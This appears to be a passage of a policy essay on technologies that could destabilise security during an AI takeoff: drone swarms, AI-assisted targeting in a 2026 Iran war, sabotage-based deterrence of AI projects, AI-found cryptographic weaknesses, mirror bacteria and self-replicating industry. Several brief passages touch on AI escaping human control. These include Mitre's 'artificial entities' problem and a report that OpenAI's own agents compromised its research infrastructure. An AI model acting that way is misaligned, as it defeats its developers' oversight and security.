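A tenfold saving looks optimistic unless materials and manufacturing also become cheaper. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31% to 51% of their money on a category that includes parts and physical labour as well as engineering. If physical costs made up a quarter of an interceptor's price and didn't fall, even free engineering would only lower the price from $10 million to $2.5 million, which is still more than the missile costs. Pimpale points out that parts could also become cheaper, since a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand.

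The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. This seems right for a country facing a large and varied nuclear force, but a small force with few hiding places would be in more danger.

Some strategists think that destroying even 90% of an enemy's weapons would be valuable, because losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. Others think that the remaining 10% would still do unacceptable damage, so being able to destroy the rest would mainly frighten the other side. No one can calculate how many cities a government would risk.

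The danger is greatest when one country advances faster than its rival can respond, a period Winter-Levy calls a window of vulnerability. A slow takeoff gives rivals more time, especially if the new system needs thousands of satellites that everybody can see. But better software for analysing existing images could give a country a large advantage without any visible change.

Even a detection system that doesn't work can cause trouble. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A frightened government might build more weapons or keep them ready to launch within minutes, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

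### Ten billion drones

Drone swarms threaten deterrence by making attacks so cheap that ordinary defences can't keep up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it is currently much cheaper to build and operate a swarm than to protect against one. If a drone costs $500 and only one in ten gets through, each hit costs the attacker $5,000. A defender who fires a $100,000 missile at each drone would spend $1 million on the same ten drones.

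MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten billion beetle-sized drones, more than one for every person on Earth, would fit in one large aircraft hangar. They allow 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres for each drone but count this as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. The drones would actually need 320,000 cubic metres, and the hangar they use as an example holds about 260,000. One drone for each of the roughly eight billion people alive would about fill that hangar, so the mistake makes little difference to the argument.

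The larger problem is that the calculation covers only storage. Suppose a drone weighs ten grams, including a three-gram battery. A good lithium battery that size stores about 0.75 watt-hours. If flying uses two watts, the drone can stay up for about 22 minutes. At five metres a second, it would travel less than seven kilometres, even with no wind. Someone would have to carry the drones close to their victims in every city before releasing them.

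Each drone would also need to find its target. People spend much of their time indoors, and a beetle-sized machine can't carry much computing equipment or push through a closed window. Defenders could jam its radio signals, so it might have to navigate by itself. A single factory producing one drone every second would also need over 300 years to make ten billion.

A slow takeoff could solve some of these problems, since AI can improve navigation and manufacturing. But a swarm capable of killing most of humanity is much harder to build than the hangar example suggests. Swarms that overwhelm an air base, a warship or a power station are far more plausible in the near future. Automated forces could also help one ruler take or keep power at home.

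### Ukraine and Iran

Ukraine has already used cheap drones against part of a nuclear arsenal. In Operation Spider's Web in 2025, it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields that housed strategic bombers. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes an analyst who compared the $500 cost of a drone with the tens of millions that a bomber is worth. This comparison leaves out the cost of planning and smuggling, but the attack clearly still cost Ukraine much less than it cost Russia.

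Russia had long insisted that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but it did not respond with nuclear weapons when its bombers were attacked. This showed that such threats have limits, although Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. Bombers parked at known airfields are also much easier to hit than mobile or hidden weapons.

Drones can also help defenders. Ukraine has used them to slow Russian advances, and Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders on land because attacking troops must expose themselves when they move. Azerbaijan's early use of drones, however, helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Cheap drones may make aircraft and bases harder to protect while also making territory harder to conquer.

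AI mainly helped to choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began in Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, military software powered by the company Palantir, to combine intelligence and plan strikes. O'Connor (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The total reached 13,000 within a month.

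The early attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and Iran kept fighting. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

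One of the strikes on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the military's record of the site was out of date. According to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unpublished Pentagon review reportedly also blamed reliance on Palantir's system and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm.

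The extent of AI's responsibility for the Minab strike is still disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). An old record could have caused the same mistake without AI, but a system that produces targets faster than people can check them makes such mistakes more likely.

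The war with Iran is weak evidence about nuclear deterrence because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Still, it shows that fast targeting is far from enough for a disarming strike, since Iran kept retaliating after 13,000 strikes and the loss of its leader. If software correctly targeted 99% of 1,000 nuclear missiles, it would still miss ten, which could destroy ten cities.

### Wonder weapons and striking first

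In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI poses five hard problems for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists them as follows:

- **Wonder weapons:** a sudden invention gives the first country to get it a decisive military advantage
- **Systemic shifts:** AGI changes the balance of power as armies and economies adopt it
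- **Empowered nonexperts:** AGI teaches people without specialist training to make dangerous weapons
- **Artificial entities:** AGI acts independently and may escape human control
- **Instability:** the race to build AGI itself makes war more likely

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that matched a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Fearon thinks the first two problems are too unlikely to justify an intense arms race, because a country hit by such a cyberattack could still threaten nuclear retaliation. He is more worried about nonexperts with dangerous weapons.

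Fear that a rival will get a wonder weapon could cause a war before anyone builds one. Suppose a government values its independence at 100 points. It thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and that the war would do 30 points of damage whether it wins or loses, so attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 points. If it waits, there is a probability *p* that its rival gets a wonder weapon and ends its independence. Waiting is therefore worth 100 × (1 − *p*) points, and attacking looks better only if *p* is above 70%.

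Either of two changes would remove the government's incentive to attack. If the war might turn nuclear and the expected damage from it rose above 60 points, attacking would be worse for the government than losing everything later. If the rival could credibly promise to leave the government 40 points even after getting the weapon, waiting would be worth at least 40 points, more than attacking offers.

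This calculation depends on the government's estimate of *p*, which could be badly wrong. Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close AGI really is. A company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could alarm a foreign government. Lalwani therefore advises officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a wonder weapon.

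Past governments have considered such attacks and usually decided against them. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. It also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American AI projects, because it could let American companies do the expensive research and then copy the results.

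### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing this danger is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, if one country tries to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The expectation of sabotage should deter countries from trying.

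They describe a series of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage the training of its AI.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres or their power supply.
4. Missiles or other physical attacks destroy the data centres.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries are already close to this situation, because AI projects are hard to protect. A data centre above ground can't withstand a hypersonic missile. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and spies and hackers could still get into it. OpenAI's own AI agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, which makes it easier to believe that a skilled foreign intelligence agency could too.

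Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. They say governments should make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and companies should build data centres far from cities. Inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reveal only whether a project follows the rules, could help rivals tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They see the standoff as a temporary way to gain time for better agreements.

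An important difference from nuclear deterrence is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is unclear, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, which also makes it hard to verify an agreement. A government could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

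Secrecy creates another difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend covert cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so a failed run doesn't obviously point to sabotage. But a target that mistakes an attack for bad luck gets no warning to stop. It might also blame a real accident on a rival and retaliate.

Mueller's analysis suggests that this retaliation could escalate. A country that is behind in AI might gladly lose its own project if it could destroy the leader's more valuable one. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse than equal damage to its rival's AI. That threat may not be believable after a small or deniable attack, and carrying it out could start the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

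Pimpale notes that sabotage works only before the leader's advantage becomes overwhelming, because after that the leader has already trained the most useful systems. In a slow takeoff, there may be no obvious moment to act, because each new model is only somewhat better than the last and several companies may be improving theirs at once. Saboteurs would have to attack repeatedly, and chips that survived an attack could quickly be moved to another project.

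MAIM would probably work best against a single, enormous project whose government had announced that it wanted to dominate the world. It fits 2026 less well, because the leading American models come from several competing companies that also use much of their equipment to serve ordinary customers. A foreign government would find it hard to stop the military uses without attacking the civilian ones.

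## Codebreaking and the discoveries of 2026

Most of the weapons that could upset nuclear deterrence don't exist yet, but AI made discoveries in codebreaking during 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and to show who sent them. Banks, governments and armies depend on it, so an AI that could reliably defeat it would be a destabilising technology.

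### What public-key cryptography protects

Two computers need a shared secret to communicate privately, but someone may be listening while they agree on one. Public-key cryptography solves this problem. Each computer makes a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it sends to the other. Each then combines its private key with the other's public key. Both get the same secret number, which they use to encrypt messages. An eavesdropper who has seen both public keys still can't work out the number.

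A private key can also produce digital signatures, which anyone can check with the public key. Signatures let a browser confirm that it has reached a bank's real website and a phone confirm that an update comes from its manufacturer. Cryptography also protects calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city electrical grids, as Paoletto (2026) explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

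All of this depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the most common kinds, a computer can calculate a public key from a private key in well under a second. For the usual 256-bit curves, the best publicly known way to recover the private key from the public key takes about 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about ten trillion years.

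Nobody has proved that no faster method exists. Cryptographers trust these algorithms because many people have tried to break them and failed. If an AI found a method that took 2^80 steps, the same computers could recover a private key in two weeks. With a method that took 2^100 steps, they would need 40,000 years. Cryptographers might call the algorithm "broken" in either case, because they use the word when an attack is much faster than the design should allow, even if nobody could carry it out.

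### Why a mathematical weakness is worse than a bug

In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in the popular encryption library OpenSSL. It let attackers read a server's memory, including keys and passwords, as Soghoian (2026) recalls in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Programs that didn't use OpenSSL weren't affected, and anyone who used it could install a corrected version and replace their keys.

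A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics affects every program that uses it, even if the code contains no mistakes. Programmers have to replace the algorithm, and both ends of a conversation need to support the replacement. No update can protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

### From July to December

An early public sign came on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once two computers share a key. Neither attack affected systems in use.

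Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code, which took a few hours to break a weaker version of the scheme. Subtle speed-ups, like the one against AES, are harder to verify, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). Software can check a formal proof, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states what it is meant to.

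On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Lattices underlie the main post-quantum standards, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose to withstand future quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found the research interesting but saw no threat to systems in use, according to Soghoian.

Two days later, the National Security Agency urged operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). The agency, which both makes and breaks codes, explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, released the same day, it joined the White House cyber office (ONCD) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in assessing that there was no "immediate and widespread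 threat".

Many people confused the secret discoveries with Anthropic's lattice research. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), distinguished between the two on 3 December. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels.

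After the companies' joint statement on 5 December, the public record was as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What kind of weaknesses are they? | Weaknesses in the underlying mathematics, which have always existed |
| Which algorithms have them? | Withheld, except that some are in use today |
| How do the attacks work? | Withheld |
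| When did the discoveries happen? | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No, because these rely on different mathematics |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No, according to both companies and the NCSC |

### Guessing the algorithm

In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, concludes from the NSA's detailed advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The agency told operators to look for algorithms that include these curves, but accepted larger curves and RSA, an older public-key method, as temporary substitutes. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the NSA mentioned no breakthrough in quantum computing.

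The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that none of the algorithms on it were approved for national security systems anyway, so the agency might have listed them whatever the AI companies had found. The NSA's concessions are stronger evidence. It accepted 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems, though cryptographers usually rate this as weaker than a 256-bit curve. It also allowed "hybrid" key exchange, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had previously advised against hybrids, but they are the quickest post-quantum option to install.

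Soghoian reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that somebody had broken P-256, one of the curves Valsorda suspects. This makes Valsorda's guess plausible, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed it. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also haven't disclosed whether the attacks weaken the algorithms or defeat them completely.

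### Reading old messages

An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a conversation today can record it and wait. The recording includes the public keys the two computers exchanged. If a new method later recovers either private key, the eavesdropper can recalculate the shared secret and decrypt the whole conversation. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

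Many systems make fresh keys for every conversation. This doesn't prevent the attack, because each recording contains the fresh public keys, but the attacker has to repeat at least some of the work each time. If recovering a key costs a million dollars, a spy agency might decrypt an ambassador's messages but would have no reason to decrypt most people's. Whitehouse likewise expects the new threat to remain a national security matter rather than something criminals can exploit.

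A rule that cryptographers associate with the quantum computing researcher Michele Mosca shows when stored data is at risk. Data is exposed if *x* + *y* > *z*, where:

- *x* is how many years the data must stay secret
- *y* is how many years it takes to migrate to a safe algorithm
- *z* is how many years pass before someone can break the old algorithm

Suppose the data must stay secret for ten years, migration takes five, and the encryption is broken in eight. Ten plus five is more than eight, so some of the data is exposed. A message sent just before migration finishes must stay secret until year 15, but an attacker can read it from year eight. Even a message sent today would be exposed for its last two years of secrecy. Seven years of traffic is at risk, from two years ago to five years from now.

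| Secrecy period | Migration time | Time until break | Years of traffic at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 12 |

Even an instant migration would leave two years of traffic at risk, because attackers could already have recorded it. If the break came in three years instead of eight, attackers could also, until migration finished, read new messages as people sent them.

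Signatures are different because a forger gains nothing from an old recording. An ordinary computer is safe if it switches to a new signature scheme before the break. But a device may have a signature check built permanently into its hardware. Such a device, sold in year four and lasting ten years, would accept forged updates from the break in year eight until year 14.

Until 2026, estimates of *z* depended mostly on when someone would build a large quantum computer. They now also have to account for mathematical discoveries by AI, which could happen without any visible construction project. NIST (2026) calls for cryptographers to urgently re-evaluate their projections. Outsiders can't tell how much shorter *z* has become without knowing what the AI companies found.

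### How far migration has got

About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse. People who use reputable online services and install automatic updates will get it without doing anything else. But traffic is a misleading measure of how many systems are ready, because a few large websites and browsers can protect a lot of traffic while thousands of factories, hospitals and government offices still use older equipment.

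The official deadlines are much later than the companies'. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. Britain wants its highest-priority systems migrated by the end of 2030 and did not bring that date forward after the discovery. In the United States, an executive order from June 2026 requires key exchange to be replaced in the most important systems by 2030 and signatures by 2031. Government agencies have until 2035 to finish. If an agency takes until then and has data that must stay secret for ten years, the old algorithms would have to remain unbroken until 2045. According to Soghoian, NIST plans to publish a faster timetable for retiring them.

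Replacing signatures is harder than replacing key exchange. Valsorda explains that a system remains vulnerable until it no longer trusts any old key, because an attacker who can forge one trusted signature can get around the new ones. Post-quantum signatures are also larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new standard, produces signatures of about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature. Laptops can easily handle the difference, but it may be a problem for small sensors and payment cards.

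Many organisations don't know where they use cryptography, so the NSA's first step is to make an inventory. Some will then have to replace hardware. Soghoian worries that rushing this work could take important systems down, because organisations would have less time for the kind of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000 computer upgrades.

Officials also want "cryptographic agility", the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding a whole system. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the migration, since cryptography is developing faster than organisations are used to. The lattice research makes this advice more persuasive, because organisations may have to migrate again. Anthropic saw no practical danger from its results but said they lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices the new standards use.

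### Whether anyone saw it coming

Codebreaking isn't among the dozen or so technologies on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of grand challenges. Amodei's category of people using AI to destroy and Mitre's category of wonder weapons could both include it, but such broad categories give defenders little idea of what to prepare. AI-driven cyberattacks are one of the best-known risks, though most discussion of them concerns software flaws, which programmers can patch.

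Cryptographers had prepared for a break, but they expected quantum computers to cause it. NIST asked for post-quantum proposals in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, there would have been no finished standards to migrate to. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), considered July 2026 an ideal time for AI to become good at codebreaking because the move to new algorithms was already under way. When other destabilising technologies arrive, there may be no defence that people have already spent years developing for another reason.

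About four months passed between the attack on HAWK and the NSA's warning, which was long enough for the public to expect more discoveries but far too short for a government to migrate its cryptography. Like AI's results in pure mathematics that year, the discoveries required no new factory or laboratory.

### Telling governments before the public

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the program's maker and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. But a widely used algorithm has no single owner, and warning all its users would also warn attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their findings first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

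Secrecy gave defenders time, but it made the danger hard to judge. Bitcoin, which uses a 256-bit elliptic curve for its signatures, fell sharply in price, as did other cryptocurrencies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who added that people shouldn't hoard food. NIST published one short statement that named no algorithms, and Soghoian understands that the experts who knew more had promised to keep quiet. Naming the algorithms would have helped organisations decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

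The US government may now want more control over such research. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for AI researchers doing sensitive codebreaking work, and a right to see significant findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly paused their cryptography research at the agency's request, with Anthropic doing so as early as October. The NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

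A long pause would probably do more harm than good. Two American companies separately found weaknesses, so a foreign developer with a similar model might find them too. Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making such discoveries. Withholding the details of an attack for a few months is easier to justify if defenders use the time to migrate.

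Giving the NSA the first look would create a conflict of interest, because the agency could use a weakness to spy on foreign governments for as long as no one else knew about it. The US government has a process for weighing secrecy against public safety when it discovers software flaws. Soghoian argues that this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions, because the public suffers much of the harm if a weakness stays secret too long.

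## Self-replicating organisms, molecular manufacturing and self-expanding industry

AI weakened some of the world's cryptography without anyone building anything. Mirror bacteria, molecular manufacturing and self-expanding industry would all need laboratories or factories to get started, but each could then grow without further human effort. Forty doublings turn one of anything into about a trillion. A microbe that doubled once a day would reach that number in under six weeks, while a stock of factories that doubled every 2.5 years would take a century. The danger from each technology depends mostly on how quickly it doubles and what eventually stops it.

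### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but no rotation makes one match the other. Chemists call this handedness chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed nucleotides. In a mirror bacterium, every chiral molecule would have the opposite handedness.

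Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and would have to reverse the handedness of all of a cell's molecules at once. Given suitable food, a mirror bacterium should work as well as an ordinary one. Its contact with other life would cause trouble, because antibodies, enzymes and viruses recognise their targets largely by shape, and molecules with the wrong handedness fit them poorly.

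*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) is the main assessment of the danger. Most of its 38 authors were sceptical of the risk at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. The paper cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells display, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Outside the body, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to consume them.

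Mirror bacteria could find enough to eat in many environments, even though much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. Some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and many environments contain enough of these. Adamala and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and causes lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they don't estimate how likely this is.

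Weakening the bacteria wouldn't solve the problem. A weakened strain could escape through evolution or human error, and once it existed, others could copy the work and leave out the safeguards.

Scientists once thought that mirror life would be safe because it would be isolated from other life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed using it as a contained system for experiments. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to design and build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Church later co-signed the 2024 warning. Mirror life would be a Type 0 vulnerability in Bostrom's scheme, a technology with a hidden risk of accidental disaster, and researchers seem to have noticed the risk in time.

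### How strong the evidence is

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks mirror organisms would probably be less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. He notes in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and he thinks chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily.

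Perrin's point about antibiotics is reasonable for treating patients. By symmetry, the mirror image of a working antibiotic should bind to the mirror image of its target. Existing drugs look less reliable, since they bound mirror targets less well in the simulations reported in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*. But no one can treat whole forests, insect populations and oceans with antibiotics, which is why Adamala and colleagues expect countermeasures to offer only local protection.

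The evidence about immunity is weaker on both sides because it comes from isolated molecules rather than whole organisms. The experiment that would settle the matter is too dangerous to do. As a safer substitute, *Microbial Primer* suggests observing how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, which should resemble how mirror bacteria would grow on ordinary ones.

The benefits of making mirror bacteria are so small that the case against it holds even if the worst outcome is unlikely. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without living mirror cells. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) likewise consider the molecules worth pursuing and the organisms far too risky. Some researchers object more to the proposed rules than to the warning. Participants at two symposia in Japan, described in *Mirror life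 at the crossroads*, wanted a framework based on evidence and open discussion with the public.

### Where to draw the line

The hard part of regulation is deciding which steps towards a mirror cell are acceptable. Much of the argument concerns mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and each one contains more than 50 proteins itself. A mirror version could make useful molecules easier to produce, but it would also remove a major obstacle to mirror life. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, told BBC Science Focus that the line should be well short of a living bacterium, because if it were drawn just before one, overstepping it slightly would already put the world at risk.

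Adamala and colleagues want funders to reject any project that aims to create mirror bacteria, and governments to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would not restrict research on individual molecules. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for agreed "red lines" and suggests a global forum to set them. In July 2026, experts were still discussing a moratorium, a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on what mirror DNA companies may sell.

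In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual approach of adjusting rules as problems appear would fail because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They advise the United States to work with China from the start and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying to. This is unusual advice for RAND to give about a possible weapon, but it makes sense because a country that released mirror bacteria could not protect its own crops and people.

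Researchers estimate that creating mirror microbes would take another ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. AI could shorten this, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that models have very little data on mirror molecules to learn from. Even if AI made half of a 20-year project ten times faster, the project would still take 11 years. Mirror bacteria are therefore unlikely early in a slow takeoff and more plausible near the end, especially if robots have sped up laboratory work by then. Many governments and companies could already afford the project, so the main protection is that almost nobody wants to create mirror bacteria.

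### Building with molecules

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into exactly the right places. In principle, one machine could make computer chips, medicines or weapons from cheap raw materials.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the main technical case for molecular manufacturing in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. Living cells show that molecular machines can follow instructions, because ribosomes join amino acids in the order a gene specifies. But a cell's machinery is soft and works in water, where molecules drift until they happen to meet. Drexler proposed stiff machines made of diamond-like material. Each would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against a chosen spot, so the reaction would happen only there. Other machines would join the resulting pieces into larger ones. Drexler calculated that a desktop factory weighing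 about a kilogram could produce a kilogram of goods in about an hour.

If such a factory could also copy itself every hour, 30 doublings would turn one kilogram into about a million tonnes in little more than a day. In practice, someone would have to supply a million tonnes of raw material and get rid of an enormous amount of heat.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular manufacturing was impossible. In a 2001 *Scientific American* article, he argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that they wouldn't fit in the space. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also argued that the fingers would be "sticky", because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

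Drexler replied that the design had no such fingers. Ribosomes and enzymes carry out precise chemistry without gripping every atom separately, so if all molecular assembly were impossible, life would be too. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the intended reaction.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, but Smalley's objection about chemistry is harder to answer. Nobody has shown that dry, rigid tools can carry out a wide range of reactions reliably. If one placement in a million went wrong, an object of a billion atoms, too small to see, would contain about a thousand mistakes. A US National Academies committee reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict such a system's speed, error rate or range of reactions.

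### What exists so far

Researchers have been placing single atoms for decades. In 1989, scientists at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester made a small molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. The machine took hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms many every second. These experiments showed some control over individual atoms and molecules, but they did not come close to producing useful quantities of material.

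Protein design has gone much further. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. Researchers can now use software to design proteins that bind to a chosen target, assemble into cages or speed up certain reactions, and then use cells to make them. South Korea approved a COVID vaccine based on a designed protein in 2022. Baker's group has also designed rings and axles that fit together like parts of a rotor, but they are turned by random molecular motion, not by a motor.

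*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that synthetic biology could lead to atomically precise manufacturing, because biologists are learning to redesign the machinery that builds proteins. Drexler has also argued that AI has unblocked progress in this area. Proteins could be used to make sturdier tools, which might then make even sturdier ones. But proteins fall apart at temperatures a car engine easily withstands, and no one has taken even the first of these steps towards a general-purpose factory.

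Drexler's earlier writing also popularized the fear of "grey goo", tiny machines that consume the natural world to make copies of themselves. Drexler later argued that a useful factory wouldn't need this ability. A machine fixed to a bench and running on purified chemicals couldn't survive in the wild. The more likely danger is that people would use the factory to make large numbers of weapons, or to build things like mirror bacteria that could survive on their own.

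In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill place atomically precise manufacturing last, after a stage in which AI directs human workers and another in which robots reproduce themselves. That order seems right, because atomically precise manufacturing is very unlikely early in a slow takeoff and may well need superintelligence.

### Factories that build factories

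Today, building more machines has limited value because there aren't enough workers to operate them. If AI and robots could do that work, factories could make the parts for new factories and the robots to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

In their example, automated factories can produce an equal number of new factories in two years. Their owners put 75% of them to work on this and use the rest to make other goods, so the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years. The doubling time is

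2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.75 ≈ 2.5 years

The share that goes into expansion makes a large difference.

| Share of factories building new factories | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 years | 2.5× |
| 50% | 3.4 years | 7.6× |
| 75% | 2.5 years | 16× |
| 100% | 2 years | 32× |

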